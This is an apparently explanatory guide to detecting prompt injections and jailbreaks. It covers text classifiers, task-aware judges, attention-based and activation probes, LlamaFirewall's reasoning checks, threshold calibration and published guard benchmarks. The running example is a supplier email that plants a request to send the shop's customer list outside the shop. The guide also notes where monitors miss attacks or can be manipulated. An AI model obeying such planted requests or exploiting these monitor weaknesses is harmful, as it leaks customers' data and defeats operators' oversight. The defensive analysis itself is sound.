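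Suppose an employee of the shop asks the assistant to update the stock records from the day's supplier emails. One email lists new kettle prices and asks the shop to replace the old prices. Further down, it asks for a copy of the customer list to be sent to an address outside the shop. The email does not mention any earlier instructions.

A text-only detector like Prompt Guard 2 receives the email but not the staff member's request. The email contains two businesslike requests and no explicit attempt to override anything, so "benign" is the correct label under Meta's definition, and the software passes the email to the assistant. A stricter detector that flags every instruction would stop this email, but it would also stop a genuine price list.

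Liu tested a task-aware alternative, in which an ordinary language model receives the user's request and one tool output, then judges whether the output is steering the assistant towards anything outside that request. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first token of the reply, much as in Shieldstral. In the supplier example, the judge should answer "Yes" because the staff member's request for stock updates covers the new kettle prices but not the customer list. If the supplier had sent only the prices, the correct answer would be "No".

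The judge is separate from the assistant and doesn't need access to the assistant's weights, but it takes more compute to run than a small encoder. Liu's judges had 7 and 8 billion parameters, at least 80 times as many as Prompt Guard 2. Kale and Vishwanath say a check by a language model takes around a second per item.

A judge also depends on how clearly the user has stated the task. If the staff member had written "Deal with today's supplier emails", the judge would have little basis for deciding whether sending a customer list was part of the job. If the assistant works through the inbox overnight, there may be no staff request, and the shop would have to give the judge the assistant's standing instructions instead.

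The wording of the judge's question also affects which attacks it catches. Liu divides planted instructions into those that trigger an action, such as a payment, those that start an unrelated task, and those that change how the assistant does the user's own task. A judge asked about unrequested actions may miss a line that makes the assistant describe one supplier's kettles more favourably. A false price contains no instruction, so even a perfect injection detector would let it through. Planted text might also manipulate the judge, or any other guard built on a language model.

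Labels for a text's origin are a simpler addition. Sheltron, a small detector released in 2026, takes labels for the role and source of each text. In principle, these let a detector treat a sentence from an outside email differently from the same sentence typed by staff. They don't separate the two requests in the kettle email, because both come from the same sender. Sheltron can also accept the user's goal, although its documentation does not describe this use. When Liu supplied the goal, false alarms rose from about 11% to 26% on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A detector probably has to learn from training examples how the user's goal bears on a text before supplying the goal can help.

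A judge can also check what the assistant proposes to do. *The Task Shield* (2024) asks a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each proposed tool call contributes to each of the user's instructions. Reasonable intermediate steps count, so opening the price table would score well even though the staff member never mentioned it. Emailing the customer list should score 0. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar check, which compares the user's goal with the assistant's action and returns a confidence that something is wrong. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the assistant calls a weather function for Tokyo, and the check returns a confidence of 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.7. The check does not flag actions that are merely a poor way of reaching the goal.

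A detector that checks the assistant's actions raises no alarm when the assistant reads a planted instruction and ignores it. But the check happens after the planted text has entered the assistant's context, and it must finish before the software carries out the action.

### Separating helpful instructions from conflicting ones

AlignSentinel compares the text with the request by examining how the main model processes them. Jia and colleagues sort tool outputs into three classes. For example, a user asks a shopping assistant about promotions on fashion items:

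- Non-instruction: the search tool returns a list of discounts.
- Aligned instruction: it returns the discounts and advises checking product pages for codes.
- Misaligned instruction: it returns the discounts and asks which expensive items people nearby have added to their wishlists.

The software should block only the misaligned output. Jia and colleagues argue that training on three classes teaches the classifier to distinguish helpful instructions from conflicting ones, which can be worded similarly. In the teaching domain, one of eight they tested, a two-class version wrongly flagged 4% of harmless tool outputs, while the three-class version wrongly flagged 1%.

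The classifier's input is attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that earlier token influences the result. In every layer, units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Jia and colleagues found that the model tends to give the user's request less weight when processing tokens in a misaligned tool output than when processing tokens in the other two classes.

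For token i of the tool output and token j of the request, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all heads in all layers into a list, zᵢⱼ. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each would give 1,024 numbers per pair. If the tool output has n tokens and the request has k, the simpler version of AlignSentinel averages the lists:

z̄ = (1 / (n × k)) × Σ zᵢⱼ

A small neural network turns this average into a probability for each class. A plain average could hide unusual patterns in a few pairs, so the more accurate version passes each pair's list through a small network before averaging.

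To test the method, Jia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write examples for 80 imaginary agents, ten in each of eight areas such as coding, messaging and shopping. Each agent had about 400 tool outputs, half of them misaligned and a quarter in each of the other two classes. They trained the classifier on eight agents in each area and tested it on the other two. With Qwen3-8B as the main model, the more accurate version had miss and false-alarm rates of 1% or less in every area. Elsewhere, *AlignSentinel* gives averages of 2% and 1% for the same set-up and does not explain the discrepancy. Most of the remaining errors confused aligned instructions with plain information, which is harmless because the software lets both through.

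Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 70% of the misaligned tool outputs in every area of this test and raised almost no false alarms. This is roughly what we would expect from its narrower definition, since an instruction can conflict with the user's task without explicitly overriding anything.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's phrasing habits. Jia and colleagues therefore also tried the classifier on existing test sets. On OpenPromptInjection, the more accurate version missed at most 5% of attacks, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 6% across three main models. These are still good results, but a shop that receives hundreds of emails a day would notice a 6% false-positive rate.

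AlignSentinel needs the main model's attention maps, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide. An operator with open weights can extract them. The method would suit the kettle email well, because it could compare the email with a staff member's request. For the overnight inbox, the shop would have to compare emails with the assistant's standing instructions, whereas Jia and colleagues compared tool outputs with a user's prompt.

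### Probes on the main model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At each layer, every token has a list of them, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads one such list. If h is the hidden state, the probe computes a raw score a:

a = w · h + c

Training sets the constant c and the list of weights w. To compute w · h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The software then uses the same formula as Opir to convert a to an estimated probability that the model has just read an injection.

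Kale and Vishwanath describe the usual way to train such a probe. They ran agents through AgentDojo's tasks, some with planted instructions and some without, and collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models. Just before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They labeled it 1 if the latest tool output contained injected text and 0 otherwise. They then trained a separate probe on each layer and used held-out examples to help choose the layer.

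TaskTracker, an earlier method discussed by Jia and colleagues and by Kale and Vishwanath, compares the model's activations before and after it reads the tool output. A classifier then predicts whether the change is a shift away from the user's task.

Probes add little computation because the main model computes its hidden states anyway. The shop could use a probe to screen every email and database record and send only the suspicious ones to a slower judge. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Customers of a closed model usually can't build a probe, but the shop can because it runs the weights itself. A probe is trained on one model's hidden states, so the shop would have to retrain it after switching to another model and should at least retest it after fine-tuning.

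The probe would return a single number for the kettle email, without identifying the sentence about the customer list or explaining the alarm, so a judge or a person would have to read the whole email. The number also depends on the probe's training examples, and Kale and Vishwanath found that probes trained in the usual way respond partly to an attack's position in the conversation.

### Checking the agent's reasoning

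*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit of security checks that Meta uses in its own products. Prompt Guard 2 screens text from users and tools, AlignmentCheck examines the agent's reasoning, and CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes. The shop's assistant writes no code, so it would need only Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck.

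Meta's AlignmentCheck compares everything the agent has done so far with the user's stated objective. It is a language model that receives the record of the agent's work and a few worked examples of the comparison. It is meant to catch injections "that appear benign in isolation", such as a request for the customer list. If the agent's reasoning turned from kettle prices to exporting customer records, AlignmentCheck should flag the change before the agent emails the records.

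AlignmentCheck produces an observation, a line of reasoning and a conclusion, which the software turns into a score and a decision. In Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file. AlignmentCheck explains that the file is unrelated to the request, gives a score of 1.0 and calls for a human decision. The explanation would save staff from searching the record for the problem. Meta's demonstration sends the record to a model hosted by another company, so a shop that copied it could be sending that company its customers' details. The shop would avoid this by running the checking model on its own computers.

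Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* lists compatibility with "opaque or black-box models" as a strength, because AlignmentCheck needs no weights or activations. But it does need a useful record from the agent. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide to using the toolkit with OpenAI's coding agent, notes that there is little to audit if the model does not show its reasoning. AlignmentCheck can still compare the tool calls with the user's request, but it may have no sign of an attack until the agent proposes the harmful action.

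Meta tested the toolkit on AgentDojo with agents built on ten language models. According to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without a guard, 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 alone and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone. The full toolkit reduced the success rate to 1.75%, 90% lower than with no guard. The agents' task completion rate also fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, a relative drop of about a tenth. The attacks came from a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the toolkit.

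*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article on the toolkit's release, reports a further test on Meta's private data, in which AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the component "still experimental". It also needs far more compute than Prompt Guard 2, since Meta ran it on Llama 4 Maverick, one of its large language models.

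*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports a second AgentDojo result for Prompt Guard 2 alone, in which 3.3% of attacks succeeded instead of 7.5%. The lower figure matches a comparison in Meta's model card that allowed each detector to reduce the agents' usefulness by 3%, while the 7.5% result came with minimal loss of usefulness. The most likely explanation is that Meta used a lower threshold in the comparison, so Prompt Guard 2 stopped more attacks but also interrupted more legitimate work.

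## Choosing a threshold: missed attacks, false alarms and cost

Lowering a guard's threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more harmless text. *CT0* (2026) measured this tradeoff for a guard that takes about 8 milliseconds per request, using disguised harmful requests and harmless requests in a similar style. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the share of harmful requests caught from 88.9% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged from 6.7% to 16.2%.

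Whether the lower threshold is worth it depends on how common attacks are and what each type of error costs. Suppose one text in 1,000 is an attack and the guard's error rates stay the same on the operator's traffic. Among 100,000 texts, moving from 0.3 to 0.2 would catch about seven more attacks and raise about 9,500 more false alarms. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost the operator at least 1,400 times as much as a false alarm. A leaked customer list could cost that much, but a refund on a kettle is unlikely to.

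### Why accuracy hides the trade

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Suppose guard A catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 19% of harmless texts, while guard B catches 81% and wrongly flags 1%. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, both would have an accuracy of 90%. On 100,000 texts with one attack per 1,000, guard A would raise nearly 19,000 false alarms and guard B about 1,000.

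Researchers also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so a perfect guard gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be usable.

A tester can also fix the false-positive rate first. For a 1% rate, the tester finds the threshold at which the guard flags 1% of a set of harmless texts, then counts the attacks the guard catches at that threshold. With 1,000 harmless texts, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

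In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argued for using this measure in prompt-injection detection. They reasoned that the usual threshold of 0.5 treats both kinds of error as equally important, although harmless traffic greatly outnumbers attacks. They tested detectors on about 24,000 items, including ordinary chat messages and application data with and without planted instructions.

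At a threshold of 0.5, Meta's first Prompt Guard detected 22.8% of the injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless items. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would want to block 3% of harmless use. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1%, and detection fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at the same false-positive rate on its own data. A guard's scores can also bunch tightly near 1. Prompt Guard still wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless items at 0.999, so an operator who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 might notice little difference.

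The ranking also depended on the measure. Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than the detector InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4% versus 12.8%).

Jacob and colleagues' own detector, which has 8 billion parameters, caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. It had an advantage over the other detectors because Jacob and colleagues trained it on data from the same benchmark, including attacks built from some of the same templates. They also chose every detector's threshold using the test items, and wrote that they should have used separate data. An operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives, as Liu points out.

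### When attacks are rare

Even a guard that scores well on this measure can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a large retailer's assistant reads 100,000 tool outputs a week, and one in 1,000 contains a planted instruction. The retailer's detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 100 | 70 |
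| Harmless outputs | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,069 |

Only 70 of the 1,069 flags are real, a precision of about 6.5%. If p is the share of texts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the precision is:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

A better detection rate would barely change this. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 70 but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs, the share would be about 41%.

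At two minutes per flag, one person would need about 36 hours to review the week's 1,069 flags, nearly a full-time job. On average, they would dismiss 14 flags for every real one, and they would never see the 30 missed attacks. They might also start dismissing flags without reading them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic alternative. But the retailer's reviewer would be in a similar position, because nearly every flag would call for the same answer.

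The retailer could avoid the review by blocking every flagged output automatically. It would then block 999 harmless outputs to stop 70 attacks.

### Tasks with many steps

False alarms add up over the steps of an agent's task as they do over the windows of a long document. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, a task has n steps with one output each, and any flag stops the task, the chance that the detector blocks a harmless task is:

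1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its false alarms are independent, it will block about 9.6% of harmless ten-step tasks. To block only 1% of those tasks, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per output. In Jacob and colleagues' test, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced their own detector's detection rate by almost 30 percentage points.

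The formula assumes that false alarms on different steps are independent. But an order database returns records in the same format every time, so a detector that wrongly flags one may flag them all. If false alarms cluster, fewer tasks fail overall, but the same kind of task fails repeatedly. With a 1% false alarm rate at each of ten steps, the share of blocked tasks must lie between 1% and 10%, however the errors cluster. An operator can measure this share directly by running complete harmless tasks and counting those with at least one flag.

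### Two guards in sequence

A second guard can remove many of the first one's false alarms. In two-stage screening, a fast, sensitive guard checks every text, and a slower, more accurate one checks only the texts that the first flags. The software blocks a text only if both guards flag it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first guard catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts, while the second catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

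- Detection: 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%
- False positives: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

In the retailer's week, the first, fast guard would send 10,085 outputs to the second, slow one, which would flag 76 attacks and about 500 harmless outputs. About 13% of the final flags would be real attacks, twice the share in the single-guard example. The slow guard would check only a tenth of the traffic. If it cost 50 times as much per text as the fast one, running both would cost about 12% as much as running the slow guard on everything. The slow guard cannot catch the five attacks that the fast one misses, so the operator should set the fast guard's threshold low.

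Multiplying the two false-positive rates underestimates the combined rate if both guards make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two stages built on the same model family, with different prompts, tend to fail on the same inputs. In the worst case for the retailer, every harmless output that fools the second guard also fools the first. The combined false-positive rate is then 5% instead of 0.5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a week. The first guard still saves computing, but it removes none of the second guard's false alarms. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that comes from another provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or applies a fixed rule. For example, the retailer could follow a text-only detector with a judge that also receives the user's request.

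OpenAI recommends layering mostly by describing its own system. Small classifiers choose what its reasoning model checks, and for subjects such as biology and self-harm they have a high detection rate, as a first stage should. Even with this selection, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check while the user reads the answer, and intervenes if the check finds a problem. This could work for a chat reply, but a shop should wait for the result before it pays a refund.

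Anthropic checks its coding agent's actions in two stages. A model first gives a one-word verdict, and reasons at length only if that verdict is to block. The same model runs both stages, so they may share some errors.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and it passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together they used 5.4 times less compute than an earlier single-guard system, although a more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The first stage used about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced it with a linear probe and made other improvements, and the final system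 flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, but a shop's ordinary customers ask about refunds all day, so a shop shouldn't expect a rate that low from a guard against refund fraud.

Some systems send only uncertain cases to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which a more expensive model judges only the scores between them. Setting the thresholds further apart sends more texts to that model and raises the cost. In *CT0*, a similar arrangement caught 94.4% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. The slow judge alone caught 96.7% at the same false-positive rate on a smaller sample, and the fast guard alone, at a threshold of 0.2, did almost as well as the combination. One reason for the small gain may be that the software flagged scores between 0.2 and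 0.3 without sending those requests to the judge.

### False alarms from single words

Some guards raise false alarms over individual words. For example, a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning message may trigger a detector trained on attacks that often contain "ignore". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They looked for words that were much more prominent in known injections than in ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones, which left 113 trigger words. A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results.

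The four open injection detectors that Li and Liu tested each let through fewer than 60% of the harmless sentences in NotInject, and Meta's first Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1%. Prompt Guard's result may partly reflect its broad "injection" label, which Meta later removed, since Jacob and colleagues found that the model could give that label to a greeting such as "hello!". A good score on NotInject isn't enough, because a guard that never flags anything would get 100%. Llama Guard 3 let through nearly every sentence but caught only 28% of the injections in Li and Liu's other tests, which is unsurprising because it was built to detect harmful content.

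As a remedy, Li and Liu gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks. The gain may be smaller on real text, because they used the same model and prompt to write both the new training sentences and the test sentences. They released the detector as InjecGuard and renamed it PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

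The remedy does not address the legitimate commands in business documents, which *PIShield* (2025) also identifies as a source of false alarms.

### The same threshold on different text

A threshold that gives 1% false positives on one set of texts may give many more on another. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, the 2026 model card for a small open guard unrelated to Meta's, is unusually frank about this. NeuralTrust chose a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts in its own validation data. It then tested the guard on nine outside sets, five of which contain harmless prompts:

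| Test set | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Labs Prompt Injection | 85.6% | 80.6% | 9.4% |
| xTRam1 Safe Guard | 81.5% | 86.6% | 20.9% |
| NotInject | 66.1% | No attacks in set | 33.9% |
| Rogue Security | 69.3% | 78.6% | 36.9% |
| SPML | 78.2% | 95.2% | 83.4% |

The SPML result shows how accuracy can mislead. The guard got 78.2% of verdicts right but wrongly flagged five out of six harmless prompts. The published rates imply that about 78% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would have been about as accurate. NeuralTrust warns that its 1% target does not carry over to other data and tells operators to recalibrate on representative traffic.

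In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a tidy collection of written instructions, then applied the same thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model it was attached to.

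Recalibrating on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% but reduced detection. On Llama 2, for example, the average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57%. Detection also varied widely between kinds. The detector caught only 11% of one kind at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of it at 7.6%. An operator who looked only at the average might miss that a slightly lower threshold would stop that attack.

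### Calibrating on the operator's own traffic

The shop should start by collecting recent harmless texts from each point where it runs a guard. Customer messages, supplier emails and order records need separate samples and probably separate thresholds, and so do languages in which the guard behaves differently. Someone has to check the samples for real attacks, because an attack labelled harmless would raise the threshold.

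The shop then decides how many false alarms it can handle, based on its staff's time and the number of steps in a typical task. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) turns such a limit into a threshold by scoring 192 legitimate replies and choosing a threshold at which no more than three of them raise an alert, a rate below 2%. This rule was set before data collection, and no test results influenced the threshold.

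A sample of 192 gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. With three alerts, the long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts to set a 5% rate, and allowed that the true rate could be about 9% by chance. A shop that wants to be reasonably confident that its rate is below 0.1% needs to test about 3,000 harmless texts and get no false alarms.

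Next, the shop should test the fixed threshold on newer harmless texts and on known attacks, and count the misses for each kind of attack. If too many attacks get through, it can accept more false alarms, add a second stage or try another guard. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best detector changed from one test set to another. On a set that mixed injections with NotInject sentences, a simple model based on word frequencies was competitive with much larger language models. The shop should therefore compare guards on its own text before it pays for a bigger one.

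The shop has to repeat the exercise when it installs a new version of the guard, starts selling in another country or takes on a supplier whose emails look different. Between these checks, it can have someone read a small random sample of the texts the guard let through, since reviewing only flagged texts would never reveal a missed attack.

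## How well open guard models catch jailbreak attempts

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, so an operator has some protection before adding a guard. Chang, Conley and colleagues (*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, 2025) tested how well those refusals hold up in eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 separate attack prompts. In a further test, an attacking language model talked to each model over several turns and could change its approach.

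| Model | Attacks that succeeded, single prompt | Attacks that succeeded, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average attack success rate rose from 13% for single prompts to 64% over several turns. Chang and colleagues recommend that companies buy AI security products, which their employer, Cisco, sells. They also used a language model to judge which attacks had succeeded, and they warn that it may have misjudged some attacks as successes and others as failures. But academic results are similar. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 kinds of jailbreak on ten models, and the attacks succeeded about 62% of the time on average against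 both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks written in less common languages in two ways in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The success rate was 96.0% when they matched keywords in the replies and 2.7% when a language model judged the replies. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons within one study that uses the same judge throughout are more informative.

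Cisco's eight models all date from 2024 or 2025. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a follow-up on 15 closed models, found success rates for multi-turn attacks ranging from 7.9% to 88.3%. Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. One xAI model's attack success rate was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on, so operators should test a model with the settings they will use in service. The follow-up did not cover finished products with content filters.

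*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested the safeguards of leading models and found no jailbreak that worked more than 75% of the time in any area of misuse against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Strong safeguards are therefore possible, at least for closed models.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the broadest test of open guards against jailbreaks. It covers ten guards and 1,445 prompts, 935 of which a guard should refuse. Public collections supplied 800 attacks and 500 harmless messages. Young wrote the other 145 prompts, 135 of which are attacks. These attacks include harmful requests presented as research or business tasks, appeals to sympathy, fictional scenarios and direct orders to ignore the rules.

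Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate guard overall, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap in accuracy between the two sets, 6.5 points, but its overall accuracy was 55.5%. Because nearly two thirds of the prompts were attacks, a guard that flagged everything would have scored 64.7%, higher than seven of the ten guards did.

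Harmless prompts also make up 38% of the public set but 7% of the new one. A guard that seldom flags anything gets nearly all of them right, which raises its score much more on the public set. The last three columns of this table remove that effect. The two columns on attacks are estimates from Young's published rates, based on the assumption that each guard handled the ten new harmless prompts about as well as the public ones.

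| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 91% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% | 92% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 88% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 97% |

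The three most accurate guards still did far worse on new attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught only about a fifth of the attacks in either set, so its reported drop of 26 points almost disappears.

Granite Guardian 3.3 looks like a better choice for a shop than Granite Guardian 3.2, because it caught nearly as many of the new attacks and passed far more of the harmless prompts. Young suggests that an operator who expects new attacks might prefer 3.2 for its small gap, but a small gap doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since one that gave random verdicts would have no gap.

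The new set has only 145 prompts, so each accuracy figure for it has a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but it means the test can't be used to rank the better guards on new attacks. Young also chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges the possible bias. All the prompts were single messages in English, so the study does not cover the longer conversations that worked best as attacks in Cisco's tests.

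### What counts as a miss

Young gives two very different miss rates for some guards. In the main table, Granite Guardian 3.2 failed to refuse 50.1% of the attacks, but in the text it allowed 12.5%. The rates probably differ because Young used a program to sort the guards' replies into "refuse" and "allow", and some replies could not be sorted. The table counts those replies as errors, while the lower figure includes only attacks that the guard clearly allowed.

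In deployment, how much Granite Guardian 3.2 blocks depends on how the operator's software handles an unreadable reply from the guard. If the software blocks the message, 87.5% of the attacks are stopped, but so are about 34% of the harmless prompts. If it lets the message through, those figures fall to about 50% and 26%.

Some of these replies answered the request. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard gave a long conversational answer instead of a label in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material the guard should have blocked. Young attributes this to the guards having started as general chat models. An unsuitable template may also have contributed, since Nemotron gave many unreadable replies when Young tried other templates. The answers can harm someone only if the application shows them to the user. The shop's software should accept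 only the guard's permitted labels, discard any other text and block the message.

Some of the expected verdicts may also have been unfair. Young's new attacks include a customer's plea for a late refund after a bereavement and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A guard trained to recognise harmful content could reasonably classify both as safe. The shop may well want the refund plea flagged, but the guard would need the returns policy to do that, and only some guards accept a written policy.

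Other prompts tell the model to take on a persona without rules, but do not ask for anything harmful. Young counts a "safe" verdict on these as a miss. This scoring favors Qwen3Guard, which has a category for jailbreaks, over Llama Guard, which has none. The ten guards' combined error rate was 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet, but 9% to 28% on direct harmful requests, depending on the category. Llama Guard 3's low score is therefore partly due to being tested on something outside its categories.

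### The same model with and without a guard

Testing a guard alone does not show how much harm it prevents, because the main model might have refused the request anyway. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Allen Institute for AI's guard of the same name, reports the best-known test of a complete system. The researchers sent 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts to Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and screened both the prompts and the answers. The attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time without a guard and 2.4% with WildGuard. The guarded system refused one of 250 harmless prompts written in a similar style.

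In the same test, Llama Guard 2 reduced the success rate only to 53.1%. The stricter version of Aegis-Guard reduced it to 12.4% but made the system refuse 16% of the harmless prompts.

WildGuard had an advantage because its training data and the test prompts were made in related ways, by collecting jailbreak tactics from real conversations and having a program combine them into new prompts. Rao and colleagues also tested a version of Tulu 2 that had been trained on prompts from the same collection as the test. Without a guard, attacks on it succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so training the main model on examples like those in the test worked about as well as training a separate guard on them. Adding WildGuard to the retrained model reduced the rate further, to 0.7%.

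More recent tests show smaller and less consistent benefits. Xu and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of two older open models and tested 13 attack methods. Averaged across the methods, the guard stopped about 69% of otherwise successful attempts on a Mistral model and 58% on a Llama model. On the Llama model, it stopped all the otherwise successful attempts from a method that makes small random changes to the text, but none from two methods that use another language model to write fluent prompts.

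In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 11.0% to 7.1%. Against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters, it cut the success rate from 13.0% to 2.0%. But it barely affected an attack spread over a conversation, which succeeded 16.3% of the time without the guard and 16.2% with it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared an 8-billion-parameter guard model with six other safeguards on an older open model. One automated attack succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model and 3% of the time with the guard in place. One of the other safeguards lowered the rate to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. The guard did less well against an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, with 19% of attempts getting past it.

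Guards' results vary partly because some flag text more readily than others. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the paper's own system. That lower rate alone may not be a good reason to choose Llama Guard 4, because its predecessor also passed nearly all of Young's harmless prompts but missed about four fifths of the attacks. The paper's system detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at one older model, while the best competing defence detected 72.0%. Checking the answer as well as the prompt raised the system's detection rate by less than one percentage point.

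### Memorised prompts and unfamiliar ones

WildGuard stopped almost every attack in its developers' test but caught only about 38% of Young's new ones. Young suspects that contamination explains much of the gap between public and new prompts. A contaminated guard was trained on the test prompts, so it may recognise them without having learned to recognise similar attacks. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so guard developers had time to collect them.

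Distribution shift, a difference between the training and test text, could produce the same gap without memorising. The public prompts often state a harmful aim outright, whereas many of Young's place it in a plausible professional setting. Because Young's prompts were both unpublished and different in style, Young accepts that the study can't be used to separate the two explanations.

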